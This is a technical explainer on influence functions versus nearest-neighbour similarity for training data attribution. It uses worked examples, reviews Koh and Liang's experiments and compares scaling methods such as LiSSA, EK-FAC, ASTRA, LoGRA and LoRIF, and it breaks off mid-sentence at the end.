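| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
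| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | +0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.2 | +0.48 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.2 | −0.32 |

Two of the four nearest neighbours have no effect, because the model fits them exactly and training without them would give the same parameters. The other two have effects of opposite sign, although their inputs are identical. No measure of closeness based only on inputs can distinguish these four examples. The two farthest examples have the largest effects, one helpful and one harmful.

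The influence estimates are too small, one of them by more than half, but they rank all six examples correctly. The errors are larger for the (0, 1) examples because each has a leverage of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for each (1, 0) example.

Leaving out the Hessian separates its contribution from that of the residuals. Gradient similarity, the dot product of the training and test gradients, gives 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The residuals are enough to get the zeros and the signs right. But gradient similarity ranks the example at (1, 0) with target 1.5 as the most helpful, even though removing the example at (0, 1) with target 1 raises the test loss more than twice as much.

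Influence takes into account how many training examples share each direction, because it uses the Hessian. Four examples determine the first parameter, so removing one leaves three to hold the mean in place. Only two determine the second, and removing either shifts it by 0.5. The distance from the test input to a training input stays the same however many other examples lie nearby. A near neighbour in a crowded region is therefore unlikely to have a large individual effect, since many similar examples remain when it is removed.

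### Influence as closeness in a stretched space

Influence and similarity are not opposites, however. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence formula as an ordinary dot product between two transformed gradients. If the Hessian is positive definite, its inverse has a square root $H^{-1/2}$, and

$$\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z) = \big(H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\big)^\top \big(H^{-1/2}\nabla L(z)\big).$$

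Multiplying by $H^{-1/2}$, which is called whitening, stretches the flat directions and shrinks the steep ones. In the six-example problem, it multiplies the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 1.73. The test input (1, 0.8) becomes (1.22, 1.39), and the training inputs become (1.22, 0) and (0, 1.73). The test input is now 1.39 from the first group and 1.27 from the second, so its nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance have changed from the first group to the second.

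Setting the Hessian to the identity matrix removes the stretching and leaves gradient similarity. Sindlinger and colleagues report cosines of the whitened gradients, to stop a few outliers with very long gradients from dominating. Barshan and colleagues divide by length for the same reason. In both cases, the score no longer predicts the size of a change in loss.

*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics (2021)* also describes influence as a kind of similarity, measured in the model's parameter space and corrected for curvature. Choosing between influence and nearest neighbours therefore partly means choosing which vectors to compare and how much weight to give each direction in their space.

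### How the inverse Hessian can reverse a sign

In the six-example problem the Hessian changes the order of the examples but not the direction of any effect. When features are correlated, it can do both. Suppose the Hessian of a least-squares problem is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two features each have a mean square of 1 over the training data, and their mean product is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A training input of (1, 0.5) and a test input of (0.5, 1) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.8, which would make them close neighbours by most standards. But their inner product weighted by the inverse Hessian is −0.66.

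The minus sign comes from the flatter of the two eigenvector directions. The steep direction is (1, 1), with a curvature of 1.9, and the flat direction is (1, −1), with a curvature of 0.1. The two inputs have components of the same sign in the steep direction, which adds 1.125 to the dot product, and of opposite signs in the flat one, which subtracts 0.125. Dividing each term by its curvature turns $1.125 - 0.125 = 1$ into $0.59 - 1.25 = -0.66$. The negative term becomes the larger one because hardly any of the training data constrains the model in the flat direction, so the curvature there is low.

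Suppose the training example at (1, 0.5) has a residual of +1, so its prediction is too low. Giving the example more weight raises that prediction. The new minimum has a higher first parameter and a lower second one, which change at rates of 2.89 and −2.11 per unit of extra weight. A plain gradient step would raise both parameters, and with them the prediction at the test input (0.5, 1), but this would worsen the fit on the many inputs whose features are about equal. At the new minimum, the prediction rises by 1.84 per unit of extra weight at the training input and by only 0.79 at a typical input such as (1, 1), while it falls by 0.66 at the test input. If the test prediction was also too low, the training example is harmful, even though the two inputs are similar and both need a higher prediction.

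Koh and Liang point out that pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either, and without the inverse Hessian every training image with the test image's label would count as helpful.

The reversal depends on how accurately the calculation represents the curvature in the flat direction. Damping adds a positive constant to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, usually to make the inversion stable, which raises every curvature by the same amount. With damping of 0.125, the inner product between (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) is zero, and with damping of 1 it is +0.27. As damping grows, the curvatures become nearly equal in relative terms, and the ranking approaches that of gradient similarity.

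Heavily damped influence is a compromise between the two methods. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping an iterative calculation of the inverse Hessian too early acts like extra damping. They suggest that accuracy in the flat directions is important for predicting the results of retraining, and a more accurate inverse did improve the linear datamodeling score in almost all of their tests on neural networks.

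### Behaviour signal, kernel and training signal

The factors of the logistic regression formula have counterparts in any model with differentiable outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, use the chain rule to split each gradient into two parts. One describes how the loss, or whatever behaviour we want to explain, depends on the model's output. The other is the Jacobian $J_x$, the matrix of rates at which the output for input $x$ changes with each parameter. The estimated effect of up-weighting a training example is then

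$$-\,s_B^\top\, K\, s_\ell, \qquad K = J_{x_{\text{test}}}\, \mathcal{R}\, J_x^\top.$$

- The behaviour signal $s_B$ is the derivative of the test behaviour with respect to the output for the test input.
- The training signal $s_\ell$ is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the output for the training input. It contains the label and the error.
- The kernel $K$ measures how far a change in the output for one input carries over to the other. The matrix $\mathcal{R}$ inside it represents how the parameters respond to extra weight on an example.

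For influence, $\mathcal{R}$ is the inverse Hessian, because the parameters move all the way to the new minimum. For a single gradient step, it is the identity matrix times the step size, and the formula becomes gradient similarity. In two-class logistic regression, the output is $\theta^\top x$ and the training signal is $-y\,\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$, so the formula produces the four factors above.

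With more than two classes, each signal has one component per class, and whether the labels match no longer determines the sign of the signals' dot product. For the usual classification loss, the signal is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted for the correct class. Suppose a test example of class A has predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, so its signal is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). A training example of class C has probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, so its signal is (0.05, 0.45, −0.5). The dot product is +0.065. If the inputs have similar representations, a gradient step on the output layer for the C example lowers the test loss on the A example. The labels differ, but the model gives B too much probability in both cases, and the step reduces that probability.

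Representation similarity keeps only a kernel and drops both signals. Li and colleagues nevertheless show that it is the exact effect of a particular kind of training. Freeze the representation $\phi(x)$ and put a linear output $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x)$ on top of it. Then take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on an artificial loss, $-f(x)$, which rewards a higher output for the training input whatever its label. The step adds $\eta\,\phi(x)$ to $w$, so the output for the test input changes by exactly

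$$\eta\; \phi(x_{\text{test}})^\top \phi(x).$$

In the six-example problem, such an update with a step of 0.1 on any of the (1, 0) examples raises the test prediction from 1.4 to 1.5. The increase is the same whether the example's target is 1.5, which is above the model's prediction, or 0.5, which is below it.

This result gives the dot product a causal meaning, but for an update that Li and colleagues constructed to make similarity comparable with other methods, and that nobody uses to train a classifier. A similarity score can measure exactly how much the test output would rise if we pushed up the output for a training input, and still be wrong about which examples raise or lower the test loss when they are left out of training. Li and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from this difference in what they measure, and that people too often attribute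 it to approximation error. In their experiments, adding the missing signals to similarity sometimes improved it greatly, which supports their argument.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, reach a similar form by starting from properties that any attribution of a prediction to training examples should have. One is that an example with no effect on the model's prediction for itself has no effect on any other prediction. They prove that the scores with five such properties are exactly those that multiply a weight for the training example by a kernel between the training and test inputs. The weight doesn't depend on the test input, and for influence it is minus the training signal.

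In this form, plain representation similarity is the case where every training example has the same weight. The two examples at (1, 0) with a target of 1 have zero training signal, so removing them changes no example's prediction, but a constant weight makes them as important as the example with a target of 1.5. The choice of axioms is open to argument, since Tsai and colleagues leave the choice of kernel to the user, and that choice can change the ranking as much as the weights do.

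### When the two rankings coincide

For logistic regression, we can read the conditions for agreement directly from the formula. Influence ranks the training examples from most helpful to least helpful in the same order as their dot products with the test input if:

- all the training examples under comparison have the same label as the test example;
- the model has the same error on all of them;
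- the Hessian is proportional to the identity matrix.

The score is then a negative constant times $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$, and if the inputs also have equal norms, the most helpful example is the nearest one. If instead all the training examples have the other label, the order reverses and the nearest example is the most harmful.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, the inverse Hessian doesn't affect the ranking when the test input lies along one of the Hessian's eigenvectors, because every inner product is then divided by the same curvature. Differences in error may also be too small to change the order of two examples at very different distances.

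The first condition is easy to meet by searching only among examples with the test example's label. The second is harder, even for a model that fits its training data well, because rankings depend on the ratios between errors. An error of 0.01 is 100 times an error of 0.0001, though both are small. The third requires the training inputs, weighted by the model's uncertainty, to have the same mean square in every direction. We can achieve this in least squares by whitening the inputs before training, but in logistic regression we have to whiten them afterwards because the weights depend on the fitted model.

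Li and colleagues tested how much the third condition matters on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They fitted a logistic regression on 20,000 training images, then ranked 1,000 candidate images for each test image, once using the effect of a single gradient step and once using the inverse Hessian. Both rankings included the labels and the errors, so they differed mainly in how the parameters responded. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.043, and the two methods agreed on whether an example was helpful or harmful only 51.7% of the time. The rankings would have been almost the same if the Hessian had been proportional to the identity.

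The two lists agreed more at the top, where they shared 38% of the examples in their highest-ranked twentieth, against 5% expected by chance. This is probably because examples with large errors have large gradients, which raise both scores. In the same model, fully refitting after a very small up-weighting ranked the examples almost exactly as leave-one-out retraining did (tau = 0.980). The inverse Hessian approximates that refitting, so the ranking that uses it better predicts the effect of removing an example in this convex case.

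## What did the original comparison with nearest neighbours show?

The claim that influence is better than distance at finding the examples that matter goes back to Koh and Liang, who wrote in 2017 that influence functions capture the effect of training "much more accurately than nearest neighbors". They based this on two findings. On one task, a dot product of the inputs gave quite different scores from influence, and on other tasks, influence predicted what happened after retraining. They did not retrain a model and check both the influence and nearest-neighbour rankings against the result.

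### Removing factors from the formula

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to separate 1s from 7s in MNIST. They picked an arbitrary test image, a 7, and calculated the influence of each training image on its loss. Then they repeated the calculation with factors left out of the formula and plotted the full influence against each reduced version. If leaving out a factor made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal.

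When the training error was left out of the influence calculation, many images got large scores even though their full influence was close to zero. The model classifies these images correctly and confidently, so they have little influence however much they look like the test image.

Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With the full formula, many of the 7s were harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so a plain dot product can't make a 7 harmful, but the inner product through the inverse Hessian can. Koh and Liang show one of these harmful 7s next to the test image. They explain that the model treats the two images as very different, so training on the harmful 7 lowers the probability that the model gives to the test image's correct label.

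This second result depends partly on how the pixels are coded. If we subtract the average image from every image before training, as is common, dot products can be negative, so some 7s could appear harmful even without the Hessian.

Removing both factors leaves the dot product multiplied by the label agreement and the test error. The points in this plot lay far from the diagonal.

The plots show how much each factor changes the score, but they can't show that the full score is right, because they use influence itself as the reference. They cover only one test image. Koh and Liang report similar trends for others but give no correlations for any of the three plots.

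The baseline also differs slightly from the nearest-neighbour heuristic. It includes label agreement, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary search because it can mark an example as harmful. A distance can't do this because it has no sign. But the baseline uses dot products, and an image with thick strokes can have a large dot product with the test image without being close to it. It also compares raw pixels, which is natural for a logistic regression on pixels because the model has no internal representation. People who use the heuristic on neural networks often compare internal vectors instead.

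### Influence against leave-one-out retraining

The second step used a logistic regression on all ten digits, with 55,000 training images and a penalty on the size of the parameters. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest influence on it, whether helpful or harmful. They retrained the model without each of these images in turn and compared the actual change in test loss with the predicted change, $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, and Koh and Liang say that the trend held more broadly.

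The influence estimates remained accurate when the product with the inverse Hessian was approximated by averaging ten runs, each using 5,000 randomly sampled training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

These conditions suit the formula. The loss is convex, the penalty adds curvature in every direction, and there are about seven training images for each of the 7,840 parameters. Retraining here also gives the same result whatever the starting point or random seed.

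Koh and Liang selected the 500 images, less than 1% of the training set, by their influence scores, so the test excluded any image with a large true effect but a small score. The experiment therefore shows that images with high influence rankings do have large effects, but not that influence functions find all the images that do.

### A small neural network

Koh and Liang then tried a convolutional network, for which the derivation's assumptions fail. They used only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training images because they had to retrain the network many times. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

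Pearson's correlation, written $R$, measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on how steeply the line rises or how high it sits, so halving every estimate or shifting every true value by the same amount doesn't change $R$. This matters for a network that has not converged. The extra training shifts the test loss by about the same amount whichever image is missing, and such a shift wouldn't lower $R$.

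A high $R$ can also come mostly from getting the signs right, because selecting examples by size of influence leaves out those near zero. Suppose the predicted changes for four examples are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the actual changes are 1, 2, −2 and −1. The predictions put both the two helpful examples and the two harmful ones in the wrong order, but $R$ is still 0.8. The 100 images probably included both helpful and harmful ones. If so, the correlation could be 0.86 even if the predictions put many images within each group in the wrong order.

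The retraining was also less independent of the original model than in the logistic regression. After removing an image, Koh and Liang started from the existing parameters and trained for 30,000 steps, 6% of the original number. This warm start probably keeps the network near the parameters where they calculated the gradients and the Hessian. The result therefore concerns how the trained network would adjust to the removal of an image, which may differ from what a new network would learn without that image.

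Basu, Pope and Feizi call this one of the few cases where influence estimation had worked for a deep network (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2020). *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) used a similar set-up and found that influence estimates agreed poorly with both warm-start and cold-start retraining.

Koh and Liang used the same kind of test to get the correlation of 0.95 for the linear support vector machine, whose hinge loss they smoothed. They tested the 100 most influential training images for a randomly chosen misclassified test image from the task with 1s and 7s. The exact amount of smoothing made little difference, as 100 times as much smoothing still gave a correlation of 0.91. This result extends the agreement with retraining to a loss with a kink, but the model is still linear and its training problem is still convex.

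### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang also compared influence with distance for two models that classify photographs of dogs and fish. They took 900 training images of each class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One model was Inception v3, a deep image network, in which they trained only the top layer and kept the rest fixed. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. This kernel measures the closeness of two images as

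$$k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. At a squared distance of $1/\gamma$ the kernel is 0.37, and at four times that squared distance it is 0.02. The model's output is a weighted sum of these values over the training images, so distant images contribute almost nothing.

For a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly, the support vector machine behaved like a soft nearest-neighbour rule. Training images far away in pixel space had almost no influence. Among the close ones, most fish were helpful and most dogs were harmful. Pixel distance and label together would have predicted influence on this model reasonably well.

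The influences for the Inception model were much less correlated with pixel distance, and both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs. In a revised version of the paper, Koh and Liang specify that the fifth most helpful image was a dog that, to the model, looked very different from the test fish. The Inception model's two most helpful images suggested that it had learned the distinctive features of clownfish, whereas the two for the support vector machine resembled the test image only superficially.

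Pixel distance gives the same neighbours for both models, so if the influence estimates are even roughly right, it can't identify the training images that mattered for both models. Koh and Liang plotted influence only against pixel distance, so the comparison doesn't test similarity between representations. That is the obvious alternative to influence for the Inception model, whose trained part is a logistic regression on the network's features. They also didn't check these particular influence scores by removing images and retraining.

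### Changing a training image instead of removing it

Koh and Liang did retrain part of the Inception model in one experiment. They used a variant of the formula that estimates how the test loss changes when the pixels of a training image change. Guided by this estimate, they altered a training image in small steps and retrained the top layer after each step. They kept the changes too small to alter the image's stored 8-bit pixel values, so the difference was invisible.

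The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of these (57%), altering a single training image made the retrained model misclassify the test image. With two altered training images per test image, the share rose to 77%, and with ten, the retrained model misclassified all but one of the 591.

This is strong evidence that pixel distance can miss differences that affect a model. In pixel space, each alteration moved the training image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, so a ranking by pixel distance would hardly change. But in the space of Inception's features, the image moved by about that average distance. A search using those features could therefore have detected the change, so this is weaker evidence against representation similarity. The attack also selects the most damaging changes it can find, and ordinary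 training images don't differ from each other in this way.

Koh and Liang describe two other applications, neither of which includes a nearest-neighbour baseline. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 20,000 patients and 127 features. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of them, picked at random, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training example. The child who had not returned was helpful and the other three were harmful. A search for patients of a similar age would have found the same four children, but it could not have shown how much they affected the prediction.

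The second application was finding wrong labels in a set of 4,147 training emails, some of them spam. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels, then inspected the emails in order of their estimated influence on their own loss. This repaired the data with fewer checks than inspecting the emails with the highest loss first or picking them at random. They didn't try looking for emails whose labels disagreed with those of their nearest neighbours.

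### Which models the argument covers

Agreement between influence and retraining is evidence against similarity only if the agreement is very close. Suppose influence has a correlation $a$ with the results of retraining, and similarity has a correlation $b$ with influence. The correlation between similarity and retraining can then be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

If $b$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.99, the range is 0.37 to 0.62, and influence is clearly better. If $a$ is only 0.86, as for the convolutional network, the range is −0.01 to 0.87. Similarity could then predict retraining as well as influence does, even though the two sets of scores differ a great deal. Koh and Liang report no comparison with nearest neighbours for that network, so their results don't show which method is better there.

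The argument is much stronger for logistic regression on MNIST. The first step used two digits and the second used ten, but both models are convex and have far more training images than pixels. Barshan and colleagues later ran the missing direct test on the same kind of model. Removing the training image ranked highest by influence raised the test loss about twice as much as removing the nearest neighbour.

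Convexity alone doesn't guarantee such a close match. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* explains that when the number of input dimensions is fixed and the training set grows, the effect of removing an example approaches a function of that example alone. When the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, the effect also depends on all the other training examples in complicated ways. Influence is commonly thought to underestimate the effects of removals in such cases but still rank them correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins say that their correction explains this pattern, but they also give an example in which plain influence ranks groups of removed examples in the wrong order.

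## How is influence computed for large models?

The influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters. For a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, that is 61 million numbers, which fit in a laptop's memory. The language model GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries and would take up about 60 petabytes. According to Koh and Liang, adding up the second derivatives over $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, and inverting the result takes on the order of $p^3$. Every method for large models therefore either avoids building the matrix or replaces it with something smaller.

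### One solve per test example

The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector, not the inverse itself. Since $H$ is symmetric, we can attach it to the test gradient:

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta), \qquad \mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,s_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The vector $s_{\text{test}}$ is the same for every training example, so each test example needs only one solve, followed by one dot product per training example.

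The solve requires products of the form $Hv$, and these don't require the Hessian either. $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, so two gradients give a good estimate:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla R(\hat\theta + \delta v) - \nabla R(\hat\theta - \delta v)}{2\delta}.$$

An algorithm that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 gives the exact product in about the time of one gradient.

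### Conjugate gradients

The vector $H^{-1}v$ minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top H t - v^\top t$, because the gradient of this expression, $Ht - v$, is zero there. The conjugate gradient method finds the minimum in a series of steps whose directions don't undo each other's progress. It starts with $t_0 = 0$ and $r_0 = d_0 = v$, and then repeats

$$\alpha_k = \frac{r_k^\top r_k}{d_k^\top H d_k}, \quad t_{k+1} = t_k + \alpha_k d_k, \quad r_{k+1} = r_k - \alpha_k H d_k, \quad d_{k+1} = r_{k+1} + \frac{r_{k+1}^\top r_{k+1}}{r_k^\top r_k}\, d_k.$$

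Here $t_k$ is the current estimate, $d_k$ is the direction of the next step, and $r_k = v - Ht_k$ is the remaining error in the equation $Ht = v$.

In the six-example least-squares problem, $H$ has 2/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal, and the test gradient is proportional to $v = (1, 0.8)$. The first step of conjugate gradient gives (1.86, 1.49), and the second gives (1.5, 2.4), which is exactly $H^{-1}v$. Its dot products with the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.5 and 2.4, the same values we got by inverting the matrix.

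Conjugate gradients can take $p$ steps to reach an exact answer, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each step is slow because it goes through all $n$ training examples. Random batches would be faster, but they add noise, and conjugate gradients work poorly with noise.

### The stochastic series

Koh and Liang's faster option was LiSSA, a method by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan that works with random samples. It rests on the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which holds for matrices too if their eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2. We can add up the series with a recursion:

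$$u_0 = v, \qquad u_j = v + (I - \tilde H_j)\,u_{j-1}.$$

$\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of a random training example or small batch. Averaging several runs reduces the noise.

With the full Hessian of the six-example problem, the recursion starts at the test gradient, (1, 0.8), and moves through (1.33, 1.33) and (1.44, 1.69) towards (1.5, 2.4). After two steps the first coordinate has reached 96% of its final value, but the second, where the curvature is lower, has reached only 70%. Stopping before the first step gives gradient similarity, which ranks the two groups of inputs in the wrong order. The groups are tied after one step and in the right order after two.

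Large networks have curvatures far above 2, which would make the series diverge. The usual remedy is a small step size $\eta$, together with damping $\lambda$:

$$u_j = v + \big(I - \eta(\tilde H_j + \lambda I)\big)\,u_{j-1}, \qquad \eta\,u_j \to (H + \lambda I)^{-1}v.$$

Some implementations instead divide the Hessian by a scaling factor $c = 1/\eta$. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that LiSSA takes the same steps as stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradients minimise.

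Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, use this connection to derive settings that people had often picked by trial and error. The step size $\eta$ must be below $1/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\lambda$ is the damping, and the number of steps should be around $2/(\eta\lambda)$. The batch size must be at least about twice the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. With a damping of 5, an image network with 11 million parameters needs about 150 steps and batches of 100. Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, needs about 2,000 steps. On the image network, the average of ten runs with batches of 10 converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data. Sampling one example at a time, as Koh and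 Liang did for logistic regression, is therefore unsafe for larger models.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix and Kronecker factors

Neural networks add the problem of negative eigenvalues. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the quadratic has no minimum and neither method converges. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) points out that damping fixes this only if it exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Most recent work instead replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix,

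$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top C_i\, J_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the outputs for example $i$ and $C_i$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters near $\hat\theta$, so for logistic regression $G$ equals $H$. For the usual losses $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, and any positive damping makes it invertible.

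$G$ is as large as $H$, so language models need a further approximation. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weight matrix is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of $G$ is an average of products, which K-FAC replaces with a product of averages:

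$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx A \otimes S.$$

Here $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ is the average of $\delta\delta^\top$. The Kronecker product $A \otimes S$ contains every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$, but we never have to write it out. To multiply a gradient by the inverse of $A \otimes S$, we write the gradient as a matrix $V$ and calculate $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block has 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 10 million.

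The approximation fails when the sizes of $a$ and $\delta$ are related. Take a layer with one input and one output. If $a^2 = 4$ and $\delta^2 = 0$ on half the examples, and the reverse on the other half, the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. EK-FAC corrects this by keeping the eigenvectors of $A \otimes S$ and measuring the curvature along each one as the mean square of the gradients' components in that direction. To apply the damped inverse, one rotates the gradient into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates back. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to calculate influence for language models with billions of parameters.

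EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, and its eigenvectors may differ from those of $G$. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that its error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. But their derivation assumes that the eigenvectors are the same, which leaves out one of EK-FAC's main sources of error.

### Correcting EK-FAC by iteration

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests how much the remaining error matters. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' method, ASTRA, uses the EK-FAC matrix $P$ to speed up the stochastic series:

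$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k + \lambda I)\,u_k - v\big].$$

If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha = 1$ and $\tilde\lambda = \lambda$, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct this answer using products with the actual Gauss–Newton matrix, estimated on random batches. Multiplying by $(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}$ makes the curvatures more similar, so the flat directions no longer converge so much more slowly than the others. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas the plain series can take thousands.

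Influence calculated this way had a linear datamodeling score of around 0.5 in many of the tests, and often 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged over several trained models. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the score was 0.6 with averaging, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, so we would expect it to do worst there.

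Wang and colleagues also calculated influence scores for small networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST using only the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the linear datamodeling score considerably. When the plain series ran longer, that score kept rising after the steep directions had converged, because the estimates along the flat ones were still improving.

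### Storing compressed gradients

Even after a fast solve, computing influence requires a dot product with the gradient of each training example. Recomputing these gradients for every batch of questions is slow. Storing them in full is impractical, because a single gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB in half precision (two bytes per number).

Projection methods store a short summary of each gradient instead. Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix with $D$ columns shortens it to $D$ numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients, and the curvature matrix shrinks to $D \times D$. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, works this way. For a large model the random matrix is too big, so LoGRA projects each layer's gradient matrix from both sides, as $P_{\text{out}}^\top V P_{\text{in}}$, using two much smaller random matrices. TrackStar is similar but changes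 the normalisation and the curvature estimate to suit tracing facts.

A larger $D$ gives more accurate scores but takes more storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage by approximating each projected gradient matrix as the product of a column and a row, or the sum of a few such products. With one column and one row, a 192 by 768 matrix is stored as 960 numbers instead of 147,456. *LoRIF* also measures curvature only in the $r$ strongest directions of the projected gradients and treats the rest as having no curvature beyond the damping. For a fixed amount of storage, a larger projection with a cruder approximation of each gradient was more accurate than a smaller projection with a finer one.

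The comparison of the methods used GPT-2 small with 232,585 training passages. The times are for 487 test passages, measured after the training gradients or vectors have been stored. EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients instead, so its time includes that step.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
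| LoGRA, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoGRA, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 26 s |
| Gradient similarity | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.33 GiB | 0.15 s |

The medium version of LoRIF is nearly as accurate as LoGRA with about a ninth of the storage. Both are faster than EK-FAC but much less accurate at that size.

The largest test used Apertus-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million examples from its fine-tuning. LoRIF needed 334 GiB and took 223 seconds to answer 1,000 queries, while LoGRA needed 1,815 GiB and took 1,088 seconds. Preparing the gradients took about 186 hours on two GPUs.

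Retraining such a model many times is infeasible, so Li, Le and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the target text became. LoRIF scored 0.26 on this test, LoGRA scored 0.18, and a version of LoRIF with four times the storage scored 0.39. However, this test measures the effect of training further on examples, which can differ from the effect of leaving them out. On GPT-2 small, the two kinds of test ranked methods mostly the same way, but nobody has checked this at 70 billion parameters.

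In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (September 2026), Heo, Rosser and Kim go further and keep only the signs of the projected numbers. They use EK-FAC to multiply each gradient by $(G + \lambda I)^{-1/2}$, then find the directions in which the resulting training gradients are largest. For each layer, they store one bit per direction and a single number for the overall size. They keep the test gradient at full precision.

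On GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, this method had a higher linear datamodeling score with 96 KB per training example than LoGRA, LoRIF and another compression method had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its score was close to that of K-FAC on full gradients, which take 162 MB per example. For the 32-billion-parameter model in OLMo 2, a family of open language models, the method needs 116 KB per example instead of 62 GB, plus 481 GB for matrices that all the examples share.

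At that scale, Heo and colleagues measured how well the method's rankings agreed with EK-FAC's instead of checking them against retraining. Across 28 configurations on GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC's top 20 had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the linear datamodeling score, so agreement is a reasonable substitute for that score on GPT-2. But it can't reveal EK-FAC's own errors. The method also keeps mainly steep directions, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the flat ones matter.

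### How damping can cancel the Hessian

All of these methods use damping, and too much of it removes the effect of the Hessian. Taking $\lambda$ out of the inverse gives

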